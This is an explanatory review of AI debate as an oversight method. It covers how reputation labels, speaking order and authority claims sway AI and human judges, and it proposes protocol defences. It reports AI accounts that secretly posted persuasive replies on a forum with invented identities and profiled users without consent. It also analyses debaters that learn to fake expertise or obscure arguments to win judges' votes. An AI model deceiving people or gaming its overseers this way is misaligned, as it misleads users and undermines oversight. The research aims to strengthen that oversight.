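Chae and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the leading models of spring 2026. The researchers set these three to a high level of reasoning where possible. All three still gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label, by about 0.3 points for Claude and GPT and 0.6 for Gemini. Labels can therefore still affect newer reasoning models. But "own" and "other" don't indicate levels of expertise, and the task had no correct answers.

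The ten judges also rated research proposals, where the label mattered less. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the score for feasibility. A label's influence can evidently depend on what the judge is assessing.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) covers expertise more directly, in 11 models, including frontier systems. Authority cues such as credentials changed 5.8 per cent of their decisions on average. In finance, an analyst's credentials changed 22.6 per cent of investment recommendations (95 per cent interval 15.7 to 31.5). Nobody can verify an investment forecast when it is made, so a judge has little other evidence, and it is sensible to give the analyst's record some weight.

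In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), an older and much smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, also responded to authority mainly on questions that depend on knowledge. Authority cues intended to lower a score did so by 0.8 points on average, but had very little effect on reasoning questions. Cues intended to raise a score made almost no difference. In contrast, Mammen and colleagues found that models were easiest to sway on mathematics. This may be because their models had no chance to work through the problems, since a mathematics problem is easier to judge than a factual question only if the judge can do the steps.

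A judge that can check the facts may still defer to a supposed expert. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judges that can use tools to inspect another AI system's work. In one example, the system had to move 200 rows of data from one database to another, and the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived. Without any cue, the judge scored the work 0.99. When given a false "expert" assessment that the work had failed, it scored the work 0.70 and marked it as a failure. A single example can't show how often this happens.

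### AI judges in actual debates

None of these label experiments involved a debate. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) notes that research on authority bias mostly concerns the source of something a model is evaluating, while a dispute requires the model to choose between rival claimants. Marioriyad and colleagues made their judges choose between two texts, but neither text responded to the other. Experiments with real debates have generally left out the labels, so they can show how well AI judges weigh arguments when reputation isn't there to distract them.

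Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge answered before and after reading the debate:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
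| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |
| People | 41% | 58% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma and people were statistically significant. The researchers had balanced the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which left them much more room to improve. The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so a persuasive case for the wrong side had more chances to mislead them. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, ended up no better than chance, even though both debaters were equally able and neither had a label.

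When AI judges discussed a verdict, the number of judges on a side also influenced the outcome, even when that side was wrong. In discussions among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a judge in the majority. Minority judges with the right answer gave way slightly more often than those with the wrong one. Panels of different models did better, and the minority judges who gave way on those panels were more often the ones who had been wrong.

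Speaking order can sway an AI judge too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku judged debates on subjective questions between every pairing of four models. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument in every round, and its own final argument went unanswered. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first.

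An experiment on reputation has to balance the speaking order, or an advantage for the second speaker could be mistaken for an effect of the label. Haiku chose the same side of a question in about 85 per cent of its verdicts, whichever models were debating and whichever side each defended. This suggests that a label would matter least when the judge favours one side so consistently, because neither the debater's reputation nor the arguments could change many verdicts.

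### Whether an opponent's reply weakens a label

A label might matter less once the opponent has replied, but no experiment described here tests this by showing the same labelled argument with and without a reply. The closest evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues' debates about programming and logic problems. These had no labels, but the judge could still place too much trust in the model that proposed the solution.

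In the three model pairings where debate helped, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with hearing only the proposer. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. If replies counteract a label about who wrote the answer in the same way, one specific objection to the argument should provide most of the benefit, and further exchanges about who is more expert should add little.

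The other two pairings are less encouraging, because their judges checked less for themselves once a critic was present. A judge that treats arguments as testimony has to decide whose testimony to believe, and an "expert" label makes that decision easy. When an opponent replied, such a judge would then compare the two debaters' reputations rather than check the argument.

A reply is therefore likely to reduce a label's influence on judges that can follow the objection and do check it, but it may do little for other judges. Researchers could test this by swapping an "expert" label between the two sides of a debate and measuring whether the judge's decisions change less when it also reads the opponent's reply. Cost is much less of an obstacle with AI judges than with human ones. Carro and colleagues' 2026 study collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI models.

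## Multi-agent debate with the speakers' identities removed

Unlike AI debate, multi-agent debate has no assigned sides and no judge to pick a winner, and its aim is a better answer rather than supervision. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced a method in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again, usually for several rounds. In the common version that *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes, the group's answer is the one most agents give in the last round.

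An agent that disagrees with another has much the same task as a judge, because it must choose between two texts that argue for different answers. Researchers can change what they tell the agent about who wrote each text without changing the texts.

### Hiding which answer is the agent's own

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared multi-agent debates with and without labels marking each answer as the agent's own or another agent's. They tested five open models, small by current standards at 7 to 32 billion parameters, on questions about graduate-level science, professional medicine, everyday situations and school mathematics. In each debate, five agents ran on the same model, and each read the answer of one other agent, its peer.

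The standard prompt introduces one text as the agent's own most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. The anonymous prompt labels them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and puts them in random order. The agent has no other record of what it wrote, and both texts come from the same model, so the style doesn't reveal the author either.

One question concerned an infant with persistent diarrhoea after an intestinal infection. An agent correctly blamed a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer's reasoning also pointed to milk sugar, but the peer gave fructose intolerance as its final answer. With the labels, the agent repeated its correct reasoning, mentioned its peer's opinion and switched to fructose intolerance. Without them, it compared the two explanations and kept the right answer.

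Choi and colleagues think such transcripts suggest that anonymous agents pay more attention to content. But, as with the AI judges shown labels, an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what decides its answer. In *Who Convinced Whom* (2026), researchers made agents answer before they had written any reasoning. Agents that went on to change their answer after reading a peer's message sometimes gave the new answer even at this early point.

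### Separating belief from the label

Choi and colleagues measure two rates among cases where an agent and its peer disagree. Conformity is how often the agent moves to the peer's previous answer, and obstinacy is how often it repeats its own. The two rates can add up to less than 100 per cent because the agent may choose a third answer.

If conformity is higher than obstinacy, the label isn't necessarily the reason, since the agent may have doubted its answer all along. To separate the two explanations, the researchers model an agent as having a belief weight for each possible answer and choosing each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Reading the two texts adds some weight to the agent's own answer and some to the peer's, and the labels can make these additions unequal. Then

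conformity = (belief in peer's answer + weight added for peer) ÷ total

obstinacy = (belief in own answer + weight added for self) ÷ total

where the total is the sum of all the weights after reading. Subtracting the second from the first gives a gap with two parts:

gap = (belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) ÷ total + (weight added for peer − weight added for self) ÷ total.

The first part is the belief term and the second is the identity term.

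Suppose Alice and Bob are now agents in a multi-agent debate about the speed cameras. Alice says the cameras worked, and Bob says they made no difference. Alice's belief weights are 3 for "worked", 2 for "no difference" and 1 for "made things worse". When the speaker labels are visible, Alice adds 1 to the weight of its own answer and 3 to the weight of Bob's. When the labels are hidden, it has no reason to treat the two texts differently, so it adds 2 to each weight.

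| | Worked (Alice's answer) | No difference (Bob's answer) | Made things worse | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | |
| After reading, with labels | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| After reading, without labels | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |

The gap without labels contains only the belief term, which is −0.1 because Alice initially favoured its own answer. Subtracting this from the gap with labels leaves the identity term, 0.2. Choi and colleagues call this difference the identity bias coefficient. A positive value means the labels pull the agent towards its peer, and a negative value means they pull it towards itself. The subtraction is exact only if the agent adds the same total weight in both conditions, as Alice does here.

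The model represents which answer a text supports, but not how well the text supports it. It treats a careful proof and a bare assertion the same, so an agent with no identity bias does not necessarily choose the more valid argument.

### Results without the labels

With identity labels, Qwen-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80 per cent of disagreements on the medical questions and kept its own in 19 per cent, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51 and 49 per cent, and the gap fell to 0.024. The coefficient was positive for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and both exceptions involved Mistral-7B. Averaged over the four question sets, it was about 0.37 for Qwen-7B, 0.31 for Qwen-32B and close to zero for Mistral.

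Some of the smaller coefficients may be due to chance. When copies of one model debate with their identities removed, the gap should average zero, yet two of the anonymous gaps were −0.157. Nine of the 20 coefficients, including both negative ones, are smaller than 0.157 in magnitude.

The labels were also not the only difference between the prompts. The standard prompt always put the agent's own answer first and the peer's last, and order alone can sway AI judges. It then told the agent to consider "these agents' opinions" right after listing the peer's, which could sound like an instruction to follow the peer. Shuffling the labelled texts and rewording the instruction would show how much of the effect comes from the labels. Still, changing the presentation changed the agents' choices, although the arguments were no better or worse.

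Removing the labels reduced harmful switches more than helpful ones. When a Qwen-32B agent had the right answer to a medical question and its peer was mistaken, it switched to a wrong answer 64 per cent less often. When the agent was wrong and its peer was correct, it switched to the right answer 15 per cent less often. If the two rates with labels were 60 and 90 per cent, for example, they would fall to about 22 and 77 per cent without them. For every 100 disagreements of each kind, corrections would then outnumber new mistakes by about 55 instead of 30.

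But the groups' overall accuracy hardly changed. Choi and colleagues prove that their model predicts this, because removing a label gives the agents no new evidence. Another likely reason is that copies of one language model usually agree from the start. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on only 1,048 of 4,900 questions. Even when the copies disagree, a majority vote can stay the same when a single agent switches its answer.

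Hao and colleagues also found that many switches aren't caused by peers. On the questions that divided the group, agents changed 37 per cent of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing anyone else's. The researchers then urged the fifth of agents most likely to follow a peer to think independently. This reduced both helpful and harmful switches, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

### Different roles, more rounds and more peers

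Choi and colleagues tested mixed agents by giving one model five roles, such as doctor, mathematician and programmer. On the medical questions, the coefficient fell from 0.41 to 0.37 for Qwen-7B and from 0.58 to 0.39 for Qwen-32B. Agents built on different models might behave differently, since they would differ in knowledge and style as well as instructions.

The coefficient rose in a second round of debate. Agents were then reading answers that the labels had already influenced, so the bias could compound.

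According to the paper's main text, identity bias can also grow with the number of peers, but the results in its appendix show the opposite. When Qwen-7B faced four disagreeing peers instead of one, the coefficient fell on all four sets of questions. An agent can count four opposing answers with or without labels, so subtracting one condition from the other removes the pressure of being outnumbered. The lower coefficient is therefore not evidence that a larger group exerts less pressure.

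Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, measured how much pressure remains when nobody is speaking at all. Six small open models answered a question, read six lines that all asserted the same answer, and answered again without writing any reasoning. The results depended on who seemed to be asserting it:

| What the model read | Right answers lost when the assertion was wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the assertion was right |
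|---|---|---|
| Only a request to check again | 10% | 8% |
| The assertion, with no speaker | 67% | 63% |
| The assertion, from numbered people | 57% | 56% |
| The assertion, from a panel of expert professors | 79% | 78% |

Removing the expert panel reduced new mistakes by about 13 percentage points, but it also reduced corrections by about 15 points. Even without the panel, the models abandoned two-thirds of their right answers.

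### The cost when one agent knows more

To check whether hiding an expert's identity does harm, Choi and colleagues measured how often agents followed a "Doctor" and a general "Assistant" on the medical questions. Anonymity reduced the rate from 52 to 35 per cent for the Doctor and from 64 to 43 per cent for the Assistant, a fall of one-third for each. But both roles ran on Qwen-7B and were right about 80 per cent of the time, so the Doctor was not a real expert. The published rates could also come from as few as 23 cases for the Doctor (12 falling to 8) and 14 for the Assistant (9 falling to 6), so the test may include only a few dozen disagreements.

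Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, used teams of four different models whose abilities did differ. They told some teams which member was the expert on each question and told others nothing. The teams either followed the standard multi-agent debate procedure or held a free discussion, and then voted. Each set had 100 questions:

| Questions | Debate, expert not named | Debate, expert named | Discussion, expert not named | Discussion, expert named | At least one member right |
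|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU Pro) | 87% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 92% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 80% | 83% | 76% | 83% | 89% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 48% | 53% | 51% | 60% | 62% |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 26% | 23% | 28% | 36% | 48% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 70% | 75% | 63% | 75% | 79% |
| Average | 62% | 64% | 61% | 68% | 74% |

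Accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower in debate and 7 points lower in discussion when the expert was not named. With so few questions, the individual differences in the debate columns could easily be due to chance. The label was also far more informative than a real reputation could be, because the researchers used the answer key to identify the best model for each question. A reputation based on other questions would point to the wrong agent more often, so hiding it should usually reduce accuracy less.

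Hiding the expert label did little harm, partly because the agents made poor use of it. In one exercise, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon, and one agent had NASA's reasoning about every item. That agent had an average ranking error of about 15 when working alone, but its teams averaged about 25 whether or not they knew who the expert was, because the other agents tended to propose compromises instead of adopting the expert's ranking. An AI judge that can't compromise may respond to an expert label quite differently, as the models that followed a mistaken physician did.

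### From peers to debaters

The label "peer" indicates only that someone else wrote the text, so it isn't a reputation. Credentials can add further influence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models facing a wrong majority without credentials conformed less when the prompt gave them a different standing from the majority. When the majority had credentials, conformity stayed high regardless of the model's standing.

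Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of real model names. Three agents scored political statements on scales from −2 to 2, read one another's scores and reasons, and could then revise their own scores. With names visible, they moved towards the others by 0.22 to 0.64 points on average, depending on the models. Replacing the names with a placeholder in that exchange changed these averages by less than 0.02. The agents still knew which scores were their own, a distinction that Choi and colleagues removed.

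This is only weak evidence that names don't matter. In three of the four groups, all the agents ran on the same model, so they had no reason to prefer one name over another. The fourth group combined Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the experiment covered just 30 statements, and the agents could still see the name of the model that had checked the facts. Dietrich reports that hiding that name too revealed effects that had cancelled each other out.

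A judge in AI debate has written neither side's case, so it has no earlier answer of its own to defend or abandon. An earlier answer strongly influences a model, though not always in the peer's favour. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models that received advice changed their answers 17 per cent of the time when they could see their earlier answer and 33 per cent when they couldn't.

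One experiment with opposed roles found no clear benefit from neutral labels. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, had one copy of Claude 4 Sonnet propose steps for cleaning a data table and another criticise them. Replacing the role names with neutral identifiers raised the share of steps that referred to real columns by 2.2 percentage points over 50 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

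Anonymity is also harder to achieve when the debaters are different models. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), four models answer a medical question and then rank all four answers with the names removed. A model might still recognise its own phrasing or a rival's, whereas the copies in Choi and colleagues' experiment all wrote alike.

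## What a debate protocol can do about reputation

The people who run a debate decide what the judge sees and what earns a reward, so they can stop much of a debater's reputation from reaching the judge. They can easily remove names, but claims of authority and writing style are harder to remove because they are part of the text the judge has to read. The measures below suit debates with assigned sides, especially when the verdicts serve as training rewards. When debaters choose their sides, a debater's record of accuracy is real evidence, and whoever uses the verdict can take it into account after the judge has voted.

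### Displayed names and remembered records

A protocol can replace each debater's displayed name and score with a neutral label, such as "Debater K" or "Debater R". It can also use two copies of one model, so that a judge who discovers the model's name has no reason to favor either debater because of it. Using copies also keeps the debaters evenly matched. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that the judge's accuracy depended heavily on the gap in strength between the debaters, which were versions of the now outdated Claude 2.

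Even a neutral label can reveal who spoke first, and speaking order can sway both people and AI judges. Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters write at the same time, or giving one side a handicap like the extra points the second player receives in Go. They also suggest holding two debates on each question, with the order reversed, and asking the judge who did better overall, though this doubles the reading and increases the cognitive load.

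A neutral label also works as a name if a debater keeps it from week to week. Drawing new random labels for every debate prevents this and keeps each debate a separate game, as Irving and colleagues intended. If judges remembered past winners, the impression a debater made in one debate could help it in later ones.

Giving the debaters new labels doesn't hide which one is the critic or erase what an AI judge learned in training. Anthropic planned to train the judge on debates between a fixed set of debaters, using questions with known answers. Such a judge could learn those debaters' habits as well as how to weigh arguments. Testing it on new debaters would show how much its accuracy depends on having trained on the same ones.

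### Swapping the labels to find a leak

Organisers can measure a label's influence on their own debates with the label swap from the experiments on AI judges. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because influences that multiply the odds add to the log-odds. Log-odds of 0 mean even odds, and positive log-odds favour Alice.

Suppose the arguments alone shift the log-odds by 0.4 in Alice's favor, and an impressive label shifts them by 0.6 in favor of whoever has it. A label that strong multiplies the odds by about 1.8, slightly more than a visible high score did on ChangeMyView.

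| Who has the label | Arguments | Label | Total log-odds | Judge's probability for Alice's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.4 | +0.6 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Bob | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |

On the same transcript, Alice wins with the label and loses without it. Averaging the two totals cancels the label's effect and gives the 60 per cent she would get on the arguments alone. Half the difference between the totals is the strength of the label, 0.6.

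An AI judge can read the two versions in separate sessions. A person would remember the first reading, so organisers need two groups of people, each large enough to estimate its odds. The check doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes a similar point about an experiment in which researchers sent about 5,000 résumés with randomly chosen names that sounded either white or African American. The name changed an applicant's chance of a reply. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a job, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name.

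The averaging fails when a label changes how the judge reads an ambiguous argument, as it did in the answering-machine experiment. Suppose Alice's case is ambiguous and Bob's is clear. When Alice has the label, the judge reads her case generously, so the arguments count for 0.9 instead of 0.4. The label adds 0.6, for a total of 1.5, which gives Alice 82 per cent. When Bob has the label, the judge reads his case the same way as before, so the total is still −0.2. The average is now 0.65, which gives Alice 66 per cent instead of 60.

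If both cases were equally ambiguous, the two generous readings would cancel out. When they aren't, the average favours the debater with the vaguer case, so training on averaged verdicts could teach debaters to be vague. A third reading with no label would expose this error, because it would give 0.4 where the average gives 0.65. But organisers who can remove the labels should use the unlabelled verdict in the first place and keep the swap as a test.

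### Claims of authority and the Zurich experiment

Organisers can limit the effect of authority claims by telling the judge to believe only what software has checked. In Anthropic's 2023 debates, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and they marked every quotation from it. A program compared each quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified. Debaters could still claim to be experts, but the judge had been told to trust only the verified quotations.

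An experiment on ChangeMyView shows how readily AI models make such claims when nothing stops them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum. According to their anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model picked the most promising one in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay. Some replies used only the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

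The replies won deltas 17, 18 and 9 per cent of the time respectively, compared with about 3 per cent for human replies. These rates cover 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers replied to, because they left out posts that later disappeared. This could bias the rates if persuaded posters were less likely to delete their posts.

The researchers had approval from their university's ethics committee, and one of them checked each comment for harmful content. But the posters had not agreed to take part or to let a model profile them, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI accounts. Some accounts invented professions or personal traumas. Jaidka and Ahmed report in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) that the researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. The moderators informed the forum in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment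 "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The study's leader received a formal warning.

Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts, after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. About 75 per cent of the comments appealed to an outside source such as a study or a law, and 65 per cent appealed to the writer's own experience. In 43 per cent, the writer claimed a personal, professional or other identity, but only 4 per cent claimed formal credentials. One comment, written as if by a tech worker, argued against giving educated people more political power and said the writer had met construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts.

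Another AI model did the coding, so the percentages are approximate. Jaidka and Ahmed note that most human replies in earlier studies of the forum made no claim of authority, but they didn't compare the AI comments with human ones in the same discussions or test whether comments that claimed authority won more deltas. The AI accounts may have succeeded mainly because they argued well. Their displayed scores probably contributed little. Each account earned only 6 to 12 deltas, and scores that low did not help challengers in the earlier experiment on the forum.

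Judging by these figures, a ban on false credentials in AI debate would probably not cover most claims of authority. A better rule would ban all appeals to personal experience. An AI debater has never worked in tech or met a construction worker, so the judge would lose no evidence.

References to outside sources need different treatment. A source such as a road-safety agency chose what to publish, so its reputation can be good evidence. The rules should let a debater name the agency, but require the debater to quote a passage that software can find in the agency's report. Debaters could still quote selectively, and a famous source can make a judge more likely to accept a conclusion that its words don't support. Debaters can also hint at expertise without claiming it, for example by writing "as anyone who has audited crash data knows".

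### Rewriting both sides in one style

A separate model could remove many of those hints by rewriting both debaters' speeches in the same plain style and at the same length before the judge reads them. Alice's "reduction in collision incidence across treated segments" would become "fewer crashes at the camera sites". This should hide a debater's habits of phrasing and prevent jargon from making a speech sound more authoritative. None of the debate experiments described here has tested this method.

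The rewriting model could also change the arguments. It might repair a gap in Alice's reasoning or drop a qualification that Bob's case depends on. Letting each debater approve the new version would help, though a debater is unlikely to object to a change that improves its case. Some technical terms also have no short equivalent, so a plain version may be longer or less exact.

Rewriting can't disguise which arguments a debater chooses. A model that always begins with a statistical objection will still begin with one, much as reviewers can recognise an author by the method when a paper is anonymous. Training would make this worse, because rewards would depend only on the rewritten text, and debaters would learn whatever signs of expertise survive the rewriting.

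*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests limiting debaters to the styles that people judge best. These may be calm and factual, but Irving and Askell allow that emotional debates might be easier to judge. They also found a drawback to hiding too much from judges. In an informal debate about computer science, they showed laypeople a finished transcript, partly so that a debater's tone or hesitation would not reveal who was lying. Even the layperson who had been present chose the liar, because the honest debater never noticed a misunderstanding about the question. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout and then showed the transcript to other judges.

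### When both copies learn to claim authority

Self-play, in which a model trains by debating itself, gives both sides the same chance to exploit the judge. In Anthropic's 2023 training, each debater's reward was in effect the judge's log-odds for its answer, apart from a bonus for general quality that turned out to be unnecessary. The label example uses the same units, so it can show what training would do. Suppose a claim of authority is worth 0.6 to whoever makes it, and the arguments are again worth 0.4 to Alice. Alice's reward is then as follows, and Bob's is the same number with the opposite sign:

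| | Bob makes no claim | Bob claims authority |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no claim | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Alice claims authority | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Each debater gains 0.6 by claiming authority, whatever the other does, so training pushes both to claim it, just as it would push both to use the manipulative rhetoric in the detective debates. The two claims then cancel out, and Alice is back at 0.4.

The claims still do harm if they take up space that the debaters needed for their arguments. If losing that space halves the value of Alice's better case to 0.2, the judge's confidence in her answer falls from 60 to 55 per cent. The two debaters' claims also may not cancel out. Authority could give more help to the debater with the ambiguous case, or to the one whose role involves making unfamiliar assertions. Using the same model for both debaters doesn't guarantee balance, as Kenton and colleagues' early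 training runs showed.

Training removes authority claims only if they lose votes. Irving and colleagues propose telling the judge to punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if that leaves the original question unsettled. If Alice lost 0.3 for an exposed boast instead of gaining 0.6, she would learn to avoid it. This works only if Bob keeps exposing such boasts. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies, so whichever one starts lying again wins. Debating against older versions of the model can sometimes prevent this.

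Scoring only wins and losses may also encourage a debater with the weaker argument to make a bold claim of expertise, since getting caught would be no worse than losing. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges give graded scores instead, so that taking a risk that usually backfires lowers the debater's average reward.

Another approach is to train the judge. When debaters are assigned sides, a claim of authority is no evidence of which answer is true, so a judge trained on questions with known answers has an incentive to ignore it. Anthropic trained judge and debaters together, and over 50 training steps the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73 to 78 per cent. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 per cent. The debaters wrote only opening statements, without seeing each other's, so the experiment didn't test rebuttals. Anthropic's update also gives no figures on authority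 claims. A judge might learn to ignore such claims on training questions but still defer to them on harder ones.

### Giving the judge one small claim

Narrowing a debate to one checkable step should reduce the judge's need to rely on reputation. In recursive debate, the debaters do this by breaking the question into smaller ones and pursuing only the part they disagree about.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the code, and the other reviews it and says that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge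 now has to check only the version number, which doesn't depend on either debater's reputation.

A dishonest debater can defeat this method by breaking an easy question into claims so difficult that neither side can find the false one, as in the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano studied. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Under the usual rules, the opponent loses because they can't find the mistake.

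Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that the judge can settle.

In the speed-camera debate, Alice might claim that crashes fell by 30 per cent and that they would not have fallen without cameras. Bob could assign a probability of 99 per cent to the first claim and 10 per cent to the second. Alice would then have to show that 10 per cent is too low, so the debate would move to the comparison sites. If Alice instead hides a mistake so well that neither debater can find it, Bob can assign low probabilities to many of her claims, and she can't reliably show which of those probabilities is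 unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does. An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. An argument with 20 independent steps, all of which must hold, is unstable. If each step is 99 per cent likely, the whole argument is 82 per cent likely, but at 95 per cent per step it falls to 36 per cent. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct. Three of the authors corrected an error in an earlier version of the proof, which defined stability incorrectly.

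The proof treats the human judge as an oracle, a source that answers a question in a single step, so it doesn't cover a judge whose answer depends on who is speaking. The method should still weaken the influence of reputation when the last claim is a version number or a location on a map. But a short claim can still be ambiguous, such as "The comparison sites were similar enough to be a fair test." A judge who isn't sure may side with the debater who seems more expert.

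Some disputes also don't reduce to one claim. Suppose ten studies favour speed cameras but all use the same crash database. The judge has to decide whether they count as ten pieces of evidence or closer to one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine related evidence. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out that a debater can also use one word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last part won't notice. Anthropic's plan avoided this by having the judge read the whole debate, but that brings back the load on the judge.

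A scoring rubric structures the judge's work without changing the debate. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they vote. In their detective experiment, judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for other judges who gave explanations. This doesn't show that a rubric would help, because better judges may be more likely to notice physical evidence, or physical evidence may have been more useful in the easier stories. A famous name can also affect the ratings, as it did with the finance paper.

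None of the experiments described here has tested recursive debate, prover-estimator debate or rubrics under time pressure. Liu and colleagues instead made judges wait before moving on to the next speech. A minimum reading time is easy to impose and may help, but a judge can look at something else while waiting. Irving and colleagues cite studies of whether time pressure affects another reasoning bias, and the results conflict.

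### What the theory assumes about judges

That other bias is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. Deferring to reputation is similar, except that the prior belief is about the speaker. Belief bias was the main human weakness that Irving and colleagues discussed in 2018. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to better ones, training judges, improving their instructions, and finding out which questions people judge badly.

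Adding judges doesn't help if they all defer to the same debater. Suppose, as in the label example, that Alice is right but Bob has the impressive label, so each judge has a 45 per cent chance of voting for her. A majority of 11 independent judges would choose Alice only 37 per cent of the time. Without the label, each judge would have a 60 per cent chance of voting for her, and the majority would choose her 75 per cent of the time. Irving and Askell note in their 2019 paper that majority votes can make slightly bad judgement worse.

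Irving and Askell also hoped to find "superjudges", people who are unusually good at judging debates, just as some amateurs are unusually good at forecasting world events. Organisers could look for people whose votes don't follow randomly assigned labels. But someone who resists labels in debates about history might not do so in debates about medicine, and they list this kind of transfer as an open question.

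The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tries to design debate rules that allow for the judge's mistakes. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If Alice's whole case depends on the judge agreeing that drivers slow down everywhere, Bob can overwrite that answer and win. Alice therefore needs an argument that holds whichever answers Bob overwrites.

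It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often judges are wrong. Judges may be wrong on only 1 per cent of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer most debates towards those questions. If judges defer to reputation mainly on ambiguous questions, a debater with a good reputation will look for ambiguous questions. The post's model also assumes that a judge's answer depends only on the question, apart from random variation. Removing cues to the debaters' identities would bring real judges closer to that assumption.

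A commenter on the post asked how to measure the judges' error rate on questions without known answers. One reply suggested comparing the judges' answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. Swapping labels is another partial answer. If the swap changes 10 per cent of verdicts, at least 5 per cent of all verdicts, counting those before and after the swap, must be wrong, because two opposite verdicts on one question can't both be right. However, this gives only a minimum for the error rate, and the protocol requires a maximum.

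Under Buhl and colleagues' safety case, a developer must show that systematic mistakes stay below some limit before relying on debate to keep an AI research system honest. This requirement covers both human judges and the AI model that stands in for them in most debates. A model that imitates people who defer to experts will probably learn to defer too.

Buhl and colleagues propose gathering evidence from trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the verdicts. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other subjects and that nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. In their view, limiting the system to technical questions about AI research should reduce moral and emotional bias but not errors in reasoning. The peer-review experiments suggest that this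 limit wouldn't prevent deference to famous names either.

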